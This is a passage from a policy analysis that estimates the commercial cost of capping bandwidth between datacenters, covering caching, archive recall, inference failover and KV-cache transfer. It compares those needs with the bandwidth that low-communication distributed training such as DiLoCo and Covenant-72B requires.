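A small drop in the cache hit rate can double the traffic a datacenter sends. Suppose users request 10 terabits per second and everything the caches lack comes from one distant datacenter. If the caches supply 95 percent of the data, the datacenter sends 0.5 terabits per second, half of the middle cap. At 90 percent it sends 1 terabit per second, and at 80 percent it sends 2. An analyst therefore needs the hit rate measured in bytes at the busiest hour, because a rate based on requests and averaged over a day could hide a breach of the cap.

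Better caching software could cut this traffic. *SILC* (2026) tests a system for short videos that decides which files to delete from the cache using knowledge of what users will soon watch. All the other methods tested produced at least 11 percent more traffic between the cache network and the content provider than this system did. One common method, which deletes the files that users request least often, produced more than twice as much in one test. Under a cap, a provider that already uses good software would gain less from an upgrade than one that still uses this simple method.

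Software changes can also increase traffic. A new feature at Meta caused one service to bypass its edge caches, which pushed traffic 10 percent above the expected peak. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that service teams and the network team need to plan such changes together.

Under a legal cap, the same mistake could put the company in breach of the law. A site that normally peaks at 0.95 terabits per second would reach 1.045 after a 10 percent surge, just over the middle cap. To stay under the cap during such a surge, the site would have to keep its normal peak below about 0.91 terabits per second. Checking new features for their effect on traffic would cost money too.

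### Six copies and one ocean crossing

Google's Effingo plans how to copy files to several destinations. In an example from Nawrot and Morton, a file in cluster A has to be copied to six other clusters, B to G. The simple method is to send all six copies from A at once. If A is in the United States and the other six are in Europe, the same file crosses the Atlantic six times.

Effingo instead assigns a cost to each network link and looks for the set of links that reaches all the destinations at the lowest total cost, called a minimum spanning tree. Suppose an ocean crossing costs 10 units and a link within Europe costs 1. Six direct copies from A would cost 60, while one copy from A to C, followed by five from C to the other European clusters, would cost 15.

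Both plans deliver six copies, so the total amount of data that the clusters send is the same. Effingo's plan saves ocean capacity, but it doesn't necessarily help much with a cap on each site's total. Suppose each cluster is a separate site, the file is 10 terabytes and each site may send 25 gigabits per second:

- If A sends all six copies, the work takes 5.3 hours.
- If A sends one copy to C, and C waits for the whole file before sending the other five, it also takes 5.3 hours.
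- If every European site that has the file helps to pass it on, it takes four rounds of 53 minutes, or about 3.6 hours, with only one ocean crossing.

A capped provider would therefore want to spread the sending over many sites, as well as avoid expensive cables. But Effingo reuses an earlier copy as a source only if the two files are identical and the same user requested both transfers. It also stores files only in places its users have chosen, a restriction that GIXtools lists among the service's design requirements. Google therefore couldn't send a customer's file through a cluster the customer hadn't chosen just because it had spare allowance.

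Network equipment can also make the copies along the way. Noormohammadpour, Raghavendra and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Efficient Bulk Multicasting over Dedicated Inter-Datacenter Networks*, tested a system that sends data along branching routes. It used 29 percent less bandwidth than sending separate copies and cut the average delivery time by a factor of up to 3.64. The sending site transmits the file once for each branching route, even if that route leads to several datacenters. The law would need to specify whether a datacenter where a route branches counts as having "sent" the extra copies, since its servers may never have handled the file.

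### Live video, news and urgent patches

Netflix can't load a live boxing match into its caches the night before. *Netflix Live Origin*, by Liu, Lynch and Newton, describes how Netflix prepares live video in Amazon's cloud and cuts it into two-second segments, which its main caches fetch as they appear. To limit the load, Netflix lets only a few designated servers at each location fetch a given version of the stream from the cloud.

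The 2024 fight between Mike Tyson and Jake Paul peaked at 65 million simultaneous streams on Netflix. Assuming 5 megabits per second for each stream, viewers were receiving 325 terabits per second in total. Netflix's engineers calculated that its caches might, at worst, request on the order of 100 gigabits per second from the cloud, which is a tenth of the middle cap but four times the lowest one.

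Live video leaves little time for delayed transfers. Netflix allows about two seconds for retries when it stores a segment. Requests to replay an earlier part of a live event can wait a little longer, so when the storage system is overloaded, Netflix gives priority to people watching live and makes its caches wait five seconds before repeating a rejected replay request. A provider near its cap could apply the same rule to its links. It probably couldn't buy more bandwidth during the event, because the bandwidth between Amazon's cloud and Netflix's network is one of the resources Netflix can't expand automatically.

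Breaking news and urgent patches are easier to accommodate because the files are small. Sending a 100-megabyte news clip to 1,000 caches requires 100 gigabytes of transfer, which takes 32 seconds at 25 gigabits per second. Priority matters more than volume for these files. If the cap sets a daily allowance, reserving enough to send one 500-megabyte patch to 1,000 caches would take only 0.2 percent of it, even at the lowest cap level.

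Filling caches at night also helps live traffic. Netflix's *Open Connect Briefing Paper* points out that local copies of films leave more room on long-distance links for live video and voice calls, which can't be stored in advance. It estimates that internet providers with Netflix servers in their networks saved $1.2 billion in 2020, though Netflix has an interest in a high figure. A cap that only delayed cache filling would put little of that saving at risk.

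### Hot, warm and cold data

Storage engineers call data hot if programs read it constantly, warm if programs read it now and then, and cold if programs rarely read it but it must be kept. Hot data needs fast storage close to the programs that use it. Storage tiering mainly moves cold data.

Hot data mostly stays at the site where it is used, with or without a cap. TechSpot reports that Google's largest storage clusters regularly supply more than 50 terabytes per second to the programs that read from them. That is 400 terabits per second, forty times the highest reference cap, and no provider would design a system that sent that much data to another site.

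The location of cold data matters much less, so a provider such as Google can move it from a full site to clusters with idle disks. If a cap prevented the move, the provider would have to buy more disks for the full site. If this cost an extra $30 per terabyte per year, keeping 10 petabytes there would cost an extra $300,000 a year, so the provider would lose at most that much by not moving the data.

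Delaying a move to cold storage costs even less. At assumed prices of 2 cents per gigabyte per month for fast storage and 0.4 cents for cold storage, keeping a petabyte on fast storage for an extra week costs about $3,700. A provider can substitute its own prices. The delay becomes expensive only if the fast storage fills up and the provider has no room for new data.

Reading cold data again is called recall. The provider has to find the file, switch on the disks if they are off, read the data, and send it over the link to a site with room to store it. The cap applies twice, at the sending site and at the receiving site.

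Meta promises to finish each read from Coldstorage, its archive of photos and other data, within 24 hours, and a network delay within this limit doesn't count against the service's performance. People who open a photo on Facebook wouldn't wait a day for it, so they presumably get it from a faster system.

The promise makes it possible to calculate how long a surge in recalls can last before it does any harm. If requests exceed the cap by a constant fraction, and Coldstorage handles them in order, then

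**days until the wait reaches 24 hours = 1 ÷ (requests ÷ cap − 1)**

| Requests above the cap | Days until the wait reaches 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |

Sending data takes up only part of the 24 hours. Coldstorage switches on its racks in rotation, and if a file typically had to wait 12 hours for its rack, the surge could last only half as long. The provider can still meet the 24-hour limit if the surge ends in time and requests then stay below the cap until the backlog is gone. Meta's test of Coldstorage with restricted bandwidth showed that write performance degrades sooner than read performance, so an estimate should not apply the 24-hour limit to data being written to the archive.

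Commercial archives may promise different retrieval times. A customer who needs an old file for a court deadline can't wait as long as one who is reorganizing a film library. The analyst should count a delay as a loss only where it exceeds the limit in the customer's contract.

### Moving the work closer to the data

A provider can avoid many transfers by changing where it stores data and runs programs. *Yugong* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) describes how Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud company, did this for the system that analyzes its business data. The system ran about 7 million jobs a day in datacenters in many locations. On a typical day, 26 percent of the data that the jobs read, or hundreds of petabytes, came from another datacenter. The amount of data read across datacenters roughly tripled over 200 days in 2018.

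A few jobs and tables caused most of the traffic. The top 5 percent of jobs accounted for 80 percent of it, and so did the top 0.57 percent of tables. Jobs mostly read data from the same day or the day before, and the amount they read fell off exponentially as the data got older. Alibaba's new system, Yugong, used three methods:

- It moved related projects into the same datacenter. Moving 20 projects would cut the traffic by 21 percent, and moving 60 would cut it by 33 percent.
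- It copied popular sections of tables to the datacenters that read them. This saves bandwidth if the remote jobs together read more data than the section contains, for example because ten jobs read the same file. More than half of the sections that remote jobs read met this test in the two datacenters that Huang and colleagues examined.
- It ran some jobs in the datacenter that held their data. A job's results are usually much smaller than its input, so sending the results back takes less bandwidth. This saved several hundred terabytes a day.

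On a typical day, Yugong reduced traffic by 76 percent compared with what jobs would otherwise have read from other datacenters, with reductions from 14 to 88 percent at individual datacenters. Over 100 days, its method of choosing which tables to copy used 25 to 45 percent less bandwidth than the simpler method Alibaba already had. The 25 to 45 percent range is a better guide to what a provider could still save if it already manages its data reasonably well.

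Even so, the savings could determine whether a site exceeds a cap. If "hundreds" of petabytes a day is read conservatively as 200, the published shares imply that one large datacenter received at least 100 petabytes a day, or about 9.3 terabits per second. Yugong reduced that datacenter's incoming traffic by 88 percent, to about 1.1 terabits per second, which only slightly exceeds the middle reference cap, whereas the original traffic would nearly fill the highest one.

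The study covers scheduled data analysis, which is easier to rearrange than video or customers' private files. A cloud provider may not know which of its customers' files belong together, and it can't always move them without permission.

### The loss for one operator

Suppose a large video and cloud company produces its new videos at one site and sends them to ten regional hubs, which pass them on to caches. The same site holds a large archive. The site sends a total of 14 petabytes a day for these two uses, an average of 1.3 terabits per second. All the volumes and costs below are assumed.

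| Traffic | Petabytes per day | Average gigabits per second | Acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New videos and ordinary software updates, ten copies of each | 3 | 278 | Until the next night |
| Live video, breaking news and urgent patches, ten copies of each | 0.4 | 37 | Seconds to minutes |
| Files recalled from the archive | 2.6 | 241 | 24 hours |
| Cold data on its way to sites with spare space | 8 | 741 | Weeks |

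If the site can use its whole allowance of 10 terabits per second for this traffic, it could send everything in a little over three hours, so the loss is close to zero.

At 1 terabit per second, the site can send 10.8 petabytes a day. The first three kinds of traffic take up 6, which leaves 4.8 for moving cold data. The other 3.2 petabytes of cold data have to stay at the original site. If storing each gigabyte there costs 1 cent more than moving it, the company loses $11.7 million a year. It could avoid most of this loss by letting the hubs pass files to one another. The site would then send one copy of each new file and live stream instead of ten, and only 0.14 petabytes of cold data a day would have to stay. The loss would fall to about $500,000 a year, plus the cost of the software.

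At 25 gigabits per second, the site can send only 0.27 petabytes a day. One copy of all the live, urgent and new material comes to 0.34 petabytes, so even with the hubs' help, about 0.07 petabytes would have to travel on disks. The link would have no room for recalls or cold data.

| Loss at 25 gigabits per second | Petabytes per day | Assumed cost per gigabyte | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
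| New files sent on disks | 0.07 | 3 cents | $0.8 million |
| Extra copies of archived files, kept where people need them | 2.6 | 3 cents | $28.5 million |
| Cold data stored at the original site | 8 | 1 cent | $29.2 million |
| Total | | | $58.5 million |

This total depends on the hubs being able to share the work of distributing copies. If the site had to send every copy itself, the live and urgent traffic alone would exceed the cap, and about 3.1 petabytes a day of live video, new videos and updates would never reach the hubs. Even at $1 per gigabyte, far less than in the film example, the loss would be $1.1 billion a year. Netflix and Google already pass files from one location to another, so a loss of this size would probably fall on companies that haven't built such a system.

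Even when hubs share the work, each still has to receive every new file within its own allowance. Relaying live video from hub to hub also delays it. If ten hubs form a chain and each waits two seconds for a complete segment, the last one is 20 seconds behind. A branching route would shorten the delay but require some sites to send more than one copy.

The estimate for the middle cap also depends on the site's other traffic. If backups, databases and other traffic use half of the allowance, only 5.4 petabytes a day remain. With the hubs sharing the work, the urgent traffic, new files and recalls still fit, but 5.5 petabytes of cold data cannot be moved, and the loss rises from $500,000 to about $20 million a year. A regulator should therefore ask the operator how much of its cold-data traffic only evens out disk space, and what it would cost to buy more disks instead.

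## Estimating the loss in cross-region inference failover

A question to a chatbot and its answer usually total a few kilobytes of text, so sending them to another region takes little bandwidth. But the model can be several terabytes, and the intermediate results its chips store during one long conversation can be several gigabytes. A cap would affect these three flows very differently, so an analyst should estimate its effect on each separately.

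### How a request reaches another region

When a region is full, rerouting takes four steps:

1. A user's program sends a request to the service's address in a nearby region.
2. Routing software there checks which regions offer the model and have free chips.
3. The software forwards the request over the backbone to one of those regions.
4. Chips that have already loaded the model compute the answer and send it back by the same route.

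If the whole region is down, nothing responds at the nearby address, so the user's program or a global load balancer has to switch to an address elsewhere. The request may reach the second region over the public internet, without crossing a link between datacenters. A cap on those links would therefore affect failover more when a region is out of capacity than when it is down, unless the law counts all traffic that enters or leaves a site.

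In both cases the destination needs spare chips, a copy of the model's parameters (its weights) and, for a conversation in progress, the history of that conversation. Some customers also need their files, search indexes and access permissions there. Microsoft warns that Foundry, its service for running AI models, doesn't provide automatic failover, and gives approximate recovery times for three ways of preparing a second region. Recovery takes minutes if both regions are already serving requests, 30 minutes to two hours if the second has its models ready to start, and two to eight hours if staff have to deploy the models first.

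### Cross-region services on sale now

All three large cloud providers sell a service that chooses the region for each request. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, customers can let requests go to any region within one geography, such as the US or the EU, or to any commercial region in the world. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* says that the worldwide option is about 10 percent cheaper and accepts requests from more than 20 regions. *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (AWS, 2025) promotes it for "unplanned traffic bursts." The requests stay on AWS's own network, so they would count toward a cap on its backbone. AWS also logs the region that processed each request, which would let a regulator check how much traffic the service reroutes.

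Microsoft offers processing worldwide, within a US or EU "data zone", or in a single region. The first two services automatically route traffic among datacenters, but Microsoft cautions that an interruption in a customer's primary region affects all traffic that first goes there. These services therefore protect better against a shortage of chips than against the loss of a region.

Google's global endpoint sends requests "to any region with available capacity", according to Pareek, a Google product manager. Google Cloud says this reduces errors when a region runs out of capacity. Customers who must keep processing in the US or the EU can use a multi-region endpoint. Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed* explains that they can buy one block of reserved capacity for the whole area instead of one for each region.

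### Bandwidth for requests and answers

A token is a word or part of a word. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume one chip handles about 10,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, and each token takes two bytes. A unit of 72 chips then needs 10,000 × 72 × 2 bytes, or about 1.4 megabytes per second. Lucid Computing allows four bytes per token and triples the result to cover encryption, web formatting and repeated attempts, which gives 5 to 6 megabytes per second for incoming text. A site of 100,000 chips has about 1,390 such units.

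| Traffic | One unit of 72 chips | Site of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Text, by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate | 1.4 megabytes per second | 16 gigabits per second |
| Text, by Lucid Computing's estimate | 5 to 6 megabytes per second | 56 to 67 gigabits per second |
| Requests full of images, by Lucid Computing's estimate | 30 to 60 megabytes per second | 330 to 670 gigabits per second |

The two text estimates fall on opposite sides of the 25-gigabit cap, so an analyst would need to measure the bytes that real requests use, including overhead, to tell whether a large text service could fail over under that cap. The 1-terabit cap leaves ample room for text. Images would also fit, but they could take up two-thirds of the cap, and a site with more than about 150,000 chips could exceed it.

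Even Lucid's estimate for text could be too low for long conversations. Many programs resend the whole conversation with every new message. Lucid's design sends each request to a random unit, whose chips must reprocess the whole conversation, so their speed limits how much text they can accept. A commercial service can store the results of earlier messages and process only the new text. If it had stored results for nine-tenths of each request, the same chips could accept up to ten times as much text, or about 600 gigabits per second for the site. The provider could avoid most of this traffic by keeping a copy of the conversation at the destination and forwarding only the new text.

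Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-machine test gives some evidence on different kinds of output. Each machine had two A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and a 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the two. The test used three models:

- Llama 2 70B wrote text answers of up to 1,024 tokens.
- Stable Diffusion XL made images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.
- Wan2.2 made video clips of about five seconds.

The image peak of about 0.7 megabytes per second occurred at one request every two seconds. Video used less bandwidth than images because each clip took more computing, which spaced the bursts of traffic further apart. If all four chips contributed to the image peak, 100,000 chips at the same rate per chip would produce about 140 gigabits per second, well above the lowest cap.

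The experiment is weak evidence about large commercial services. Four chips running small models can't reproduce a service that spreads one model over dozens of chips. The monitor took readings only every 15 seconds, and the charts show five-minute averages, so they could have missed short bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also left out the reuse of stored context, which could need far more bandwidth than the requests themselves.

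Analyzing an uploaded video is also very different from making one. If users send 100 1-gigabyte videos every second, forwarding them takes 800 gigabits per second, 32 times the lowest cap. The provider could shrink the videos first if the model doesn't need full quality.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, can also fetch large files. If 10,000 agents each fetch a 1-gigabyte file every ten minutes, and the programs that open the files run in a different region from the files, the transfers need about 133 gigabits per second. Lucid's design runs these programs outside the unit that holds the model and sends the model only the results. A provider could do the same across regions by running the programs next to the files and sending only short extracts to the chips.

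### Copying the model's weights

Lucid estimates that Fable, a large model from Anthropic, has 6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 6 terabytes. Sending one copy takes:

- 13 hours at 1 gigabit per second, the limit Lucid proposes for a single unit;
- 32 minutes at 25 gigabits per second;
- 48 seconds at 1 terabit per second;
- 5 seconds at 10 terabits per second.

Failover doesn't have to wait for a transfer if the destination already stores a copy of the model. Storing 6 terabytes in a second region costs $120 a month at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte, which is trivial for a commercial service. Copying would instead delay the launch of new models. One site would need almost 11 hours to send a new 6-terabyte model to 20 regions at 25 gigabits per second, or 16 minutes at 1 terabit per second. It would take less time if the regions passed copies on to one another.

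The provider should send the weights to each region once and distribute them locally. A site of 100,000 chips may hold about 1,390 working copies of the model, one for each unit, totaling 8.3 petabytes. If every unit fetched its own copy from another region, loading them all would take 31 days at the lowest cap and 18.5 hours at the middle one. A similar delay could occur if the boundary were drawn so tightly around the AI chips that local storage fell outside it.

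Customers who have customized a model may not have a second copy of its weights. Google Cloud keeps customized weights in the location the customer chose, even if requests come in through the global endpoint. If that location fails before the customer has copied the weights elsewhere, more bandwidth won't help.

### Stored context and the cost of moving it

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole input and stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache. During decode, it uses the cache to write the answer one token at a time. When a conversation moves to another region, the provider can either send the cache or rebuild it from the text.

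*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, gives measurements for an internal model with a trillion parameters. A 32,000-token conversation has a cache of about 735 megabytes, which eight Nvidia H200 chips take 1.84 seconds to build. At 128,000 tokens, the cache is 2.4 gigabytes and takes 7.4 seconds to build. That is more than 4,000 times the size of the conversation's text, which is about half a megabyte.

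For a single conversation, sending the cache is faster than rebuilding it, since the 2.4-gigabyte cache crosses an otherwise idle 25-gigabit link in 0.8 seconds. The comparison changes when a region moves all its conversations at once. The table assumes a million conversations of 32,000 tokens each and chips that rebuild caches at the measured speed.

| Method | 25 gigabits per second | 1 terabit per second | 10 terabits per second |
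|---|---|---|---|
| Send all the caches | 65 hours | 1.6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Send the text and rebuild with 100,000 free chips | 3 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Send the text and rebuild with 10,000 free chips | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

With 100,000 free chips, rebuilding the caches is faster than sending them, even under the highest cap. With 10,000, sending them is faster only at 10 terabits per second. If the region has suddenly lost power, the caches in its chips' memory are gone, and the provider has to rebuild them unless it saved copies elsewhere. Failover therefore doesn't depend on moving the caches, although users with long conversations would notice a pause.

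Routine use of the same technique could need much more bandwidth. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes doing prefill for long requests in one datacenter and decode in another, so that each can use the chips best suited to its work. Its example system has 32 H200s for prefill and 64 cheaper H20s for the rest of the work, joined by a link of about 100 gigabits per second. The H200s handle prefill for requests with more than 19,400 new tokens, which are about half of the total, and sending the resulting caches to the H20s uses an average of 13 gigabits per second. These results come from a mathematical model based on measured chip speeds, so they don't show how the system would perform with real users.

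Thirteen gigabits per second for 32 chips is about 0.4 gigabits per second per chip. At that rate, a site could use about 60 chips for remote prefill under the lowest cap, 2,500 under the middle one and 25,000 under the highest. A site that used 100,000 chips this way would need about 40 terabits per second, roughly 2,500 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for text.

The bandwidth needed also depends heavily on the model's design. For 512 H200s and requests of 32,000 tokens, *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates that MiniMax-M2.5, which uses an older design with large caches, needs 3.8 terabits per second. Ring-2.5-1T, a newer model that caches much less per token, needs about 170 gigabits per second.

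Agents can increase this traffic further. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyzes a service at Alibaba that separates prefill from decode. Over one week, moving the cache typically took 1.1 times as long as prefill. When an agent adds a short tool result to a long conversation, prefill processes only the new tokens, but the system often moves the cache for the entire conversation. Moving a 128,000-token conversation to a different region on each of 50 turns would transfer about 120 gigabytes, compared with 2.4 gigabytes if it moved once and stayed there. Moonshot AI's design also avoids repeated transfers by sending only the part of the cache that the destination lacks.

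Text requests and failover therefore need little bandwidth between datacenters, but some other ways of running inference need more. If many providers start to split prefill and decode between datacenters, a cap at 1 or even 10 terabits per second could restrict ordinary commercial inference. The financial loss might still be moderate. *Prefill-as-a-Service* reports that the split system handles 54 percent more requests than 96 H20s, but only about 15 percent more than a conventional system of equal cost. A provider that couldn't use the split system would need to spend about 15 percent more to serve the same users.

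### Why spare chips may run out first

Suppose a provider has *n* regions of equal size, and each normally uses the same share of its chips. The others can take over all the work of a failed region only if

**share of chips in normal use ≤ (n − 1) ÷ n**

With ten regions, each can be at most 90 percent busy if the others are to absorb all the work of one that fails. If each is 95 percent busy, the other nine have free chips equal to only 45 percent of a region and can absorb less than half of the lost work. If a customer's requests must stay in an area with three regions, each of those regions can be at most two-thirds busy. More bandwidth wouldn't raise any of these limits.

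AI chips are expensive, so providers have a strong reason to keep few idle. Microsoft lists a lack of reserved capacity in a region as a common problem for customers trying to deploy a model. Microsoft's *Business Continuity and Disaster Recovery (BCDR) considerations with Azure OpenAI* advises customers to set up the same model in two regions, but explains that two data-zone deployments draw on the same pool of capacity, so the second helps if the first address stops responding but doesn't add chips. A provider can free some chips by delaying work that isn't urgent. Microsoft, for example, sells batch processing at half price with a target turnaround of 24 hours, and could postpone some of those jobs during a failure.

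Recent failures also suggest that bandwidth has not been the main constraint. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that began with an incompatible update and affected seven regions for about 20 hours in March 2026. During the repair, the routing software had incomplete information about free capacity and sent too many requests to a few regions, which rejected some of them while other regions had room. A failure in May started in the software that balances requests. Microsoft traced another, in Sweden in September, to a service that looks up account information. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) reports that Google's global endpoint returned errors for about two hours in February after a configuration change.

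None of these reports mentions a shortage of bandwidth between regions. But there was no cap at the time, so they can't show how far a cap could reduce bandwidth before it caused a shortage.

### What each cap would cost

Failures are rare, but providers reroute requests between regions every day because demand peaks at different times in different parts of the world. *SkyWalker* (2025) finds that sharing chips between regions cuts the total cost of serving requests by 25 percent compared with having each region serve only its own users. Losing that option would raise the cost by a third. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips cost about $1.75 billion a year, and a third of that is $584 million. By comparison, one eight-hour failure a year at a site of the same size would lose the provider $4 million in revenue, assuming each chip normally earns $5 an hour.

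The $584 million is an upper estimate. A provider can use idle chips at night for batch jobs, and the saving at a large cloud company may well be less than 25 percent. AWS's prices suggest a smaller benefit from worldwide sharing. If a cap forced a customer back from AWS's worldwide option to one geography, the customer would pay about 11 percent more. Either loss would occur only if the cap prevented the sharing, and regions normally forward only the requests they lack the capacity to serve. Even on Lucid's higher estimate, forwarding a tenth of a large site's text would take less than 7 gigabits per second, which is below the lowest cap.

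The judgments below are for a site of 100,000 chips. They assume that the destination already has enough free chips and a copy of the model, and that the provider prioritizes requests over other traffic.

| Reference cap | Failover of a text service | Failover with many images or large files | Routine transfer of stored context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | Uncertain, because estimates run from 16 to 67 gigabits | Mostly fails; only 4 to 8 percent of image traffic fits | Small trials only |
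| 1 terabit per second | Intact | Intact for images; large video uploads could exceed the cap | A few thousand chips |
| 10 terabits per second | Intact | Intact in nearly all cases | Tens of thousands of chips |

Under the middle cap, giving requests priority matters most for image-heavy services. Rerouting 670 gigabits per second for eight hours would use 2.4 petabytes, or 22 percent of a day's allowance. If the cap averages traffic over a day and the provider has already used 90 percent of the allowance on backups and archives when a region fails, rerouting would use up the remaining 10 percent in about three and a half hours.

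## Comparing commercial needs with the bandwidth training needs

A cap on bandwidth between datacenters can restrict training without hurting commerce only if training needs more bandwidth than backups, video and other commercial traffic. Conventional training sometimes needs more, but low-communication training can run on about a thousandth of the bandwidth a busy cloud site already uses to send data.

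### How much bandwidth training needs

Suppose each site trains its own copy of a model and the sites exchange updates at regular intervals. Each site then needs, in each direction,

**bandwidth = parameters × bits sent per parameter ÷ seconds between exchanges**

For a model with a trillion parameters, exchanging 16 bits per parameter every 10 seconds takes 1.6 terabits per second. Exchanging 4 bits per parameter every 1,000 seconds takes 4 gigabits per second, which is 400 times less.

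The first example resembles conventional training, in which datacenters exchange updates after every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose steps take about 6.2 seconds, Scher and Thiergart calculate that this requires 131 gigabytes per second, or about 1.05 terabits per second. The second example assumes that datacenters exchange updates every 100 steps and round each number in the update to 4 bits.

If a cap allows less bandwidth than the formula requires, each exchange takes longer and training slows in proportion. At 25 gigabits per second, training in the first example would take 64 times as long, while the second would run at full speed.

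The formula leaves out several things:

- The number of sites. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a Google paper, multiply the requirement by 2(*n* − 1)/*n* when *n* datacenters pass updates around a ring. That changes nothing for two datacenters and adds 75 percent for eight.
- Waiting. The formula assumes that chips keep computing during an exchange. If they stop and wait, a link at exactly this rate leaves them idle half the time.
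- Lost quality. Copies that train separately for longer drift further apart, so the developer may need more computing to get an equally good model.
- Restarts. A site that joins late needs the model and the optimizer's records, about three times the size of the model alone. For a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 6 terabytes, which takes 32 minutes to send at 25 gigabits per second.
- Models split between sites. If one site holds the early layers of a model and another holds the later ones, they have to exchange intermediate results for every token. That traffic depends on the number of tokens and the width of the layers.
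- Other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by practicing tasks, and much of the computing goes into running the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that bandwidth limits may not stop it.

### What low-communication runs have achieved

DiLoCo is a family of low-communication training methods that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. The 2026 version exchanges a different piece of the model at each step while the chips keep computing, and covers the whole model every 24 steps. Douillard, Rush and colleagues used simulations to estimate the bandwidth it would need to train a model with 5 billion parameters in one-second steps. The figures below are the gigabits per second that would be needed to keep the chips computing 90 percent of the time.

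| Method | Two datacenters | Eight datacenters |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 104 | 183 |
| Low-communication, 16 bits | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Low-communication, 4 bits | 0.43 | 0.75 |

For two datacenters, the formula gives 80, 3.3 and 0.83 gigabits per second, so it comes within a factor of two each time.

Google also used a low-communication method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. That figure overstates the advantage, because Google would reserve extra bandwidth for a serious conventional run and didn't for this one. But the low-communication run was about as fast across four regions as in a single datacenter. In separate tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, quality was close to that of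 conventional training.

The largest public run of this kind trained a 72-billion-parameter model, six times the size of that one. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to 20 participants at a time trained it over ordinary internet connections. Each participant computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, uploading at up to 110 megabits per second and downloading at up to 500. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

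The exchange time looks too short for the published settings, which imply an upload of about 2 gigabytes. That upload would take 143 seconds at 110 megabits per second, and downloading 19 other updates would take about ten minutes. The discrepancy hardly matters for the reference caps, because those downloads would take only 12 seconds at 25 gigabits per second.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 percent and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3. The comparison is loose because the models were trained on different data, and Llama 2 had nearly twice as much. Still, the low-communication method produced a working model of that size.

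### How far developers can shrink the updates

In Google's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, rounding updates from 16 bits to 4 raised the error on held-out data by 0.09 percent, while rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long-distance fiber and found that a tiny model needed 5 bits per value. For a 70-million-parameter language model, 1 bit was enough early in training, but the simulation ended too early to show whether this would last. Missing 2 percent of exchanges made no clear difference to the tiny model's result.

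Covenant-72B avoided the 2-bit problem by sending only 64 of every 4,096 values and saving the rest for later exchanges. This came to about 0.22 bits per parameter, including the labels that show where each value belongs. The run also exchanged updates only every 30 steps. Together, these two methods cut the data sent by a factor of about 2,200 compared with 16-bit exchanges at every step. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had guessed that a 10,000-fold reduction was likely possible.

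The next table applies these settings to larger models. The 6-trillion-parameter column uses Lucid Computing's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Fable. Nobody has published a low-communication training run at either size.

| Bits per parameter | Seconds between exchanges | 1 trillion parameters | 6 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 1.6 terabits per second | 9.6 terabits per second |
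| 16 | 240 | 67 gigabits per second | 400 gigabits per second |
| 4 | 240 | 17 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4 gigabits per second | 24 gigabits per second |
| 0.22 | 1,200 | 0.18 gigabits per second | 1.1 gigabits per second |

Under the lowest reference cap, a 6-trillion-parameter run would take four times as long with the settings in the third row, but the cap would barely allow full speed with the settings in the fourth. A cap that seems strict for today's methods could therefore become useless after a modest improvement in compression.

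Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment shows the same reduction on a small scale. Low-communication training of an 8-billion-parameter model cut the data sent between their two machines from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining bursts reached 1.2 to 1.6 gigabits per second. These bursts were easy to spot in their test, but they would be about 0.04 percent of the traffic at a site sending 4 terabits per second, roughly the average for a Meta datacenter.

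### Rahman's estimate of the extra cost

Rahman estimated what slow links would add to the hardware cost of a large training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a bit less than half of what GPT-4 took. At 100 megabits per second, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one cluster. The cost rises steeply only below that speed. Compared with a link of 1 gigabit per second, the hardware costs:

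- 1.4 times as much at 300 megabits per second;
- 2.4 times as much at 100 megabits per second;
- 9 times as much at 30 megabits per second;
- 216 times as much at 10 megabits per second.

The lowest reference cap allows 250 times the bandwidth of the 100-megabit case. Rahman's figures are for many very small sites, so they don't transfer directly to a cloud provider with a few large ones, but the provider would probably do better. Most of the lost efficiency in the simulation comes from averaging updates from many copies of the model. Efficiency is about 80 percent with two copies and 37 percent with 34, although the two cases also differ in model size. Exchanging updates less often typically reduces efficiency by only 2 to 10 percent. Small sites, unlike large ones, also lack the memory for the best model size, which reduces quality in a way the threefold figure doesn't include.

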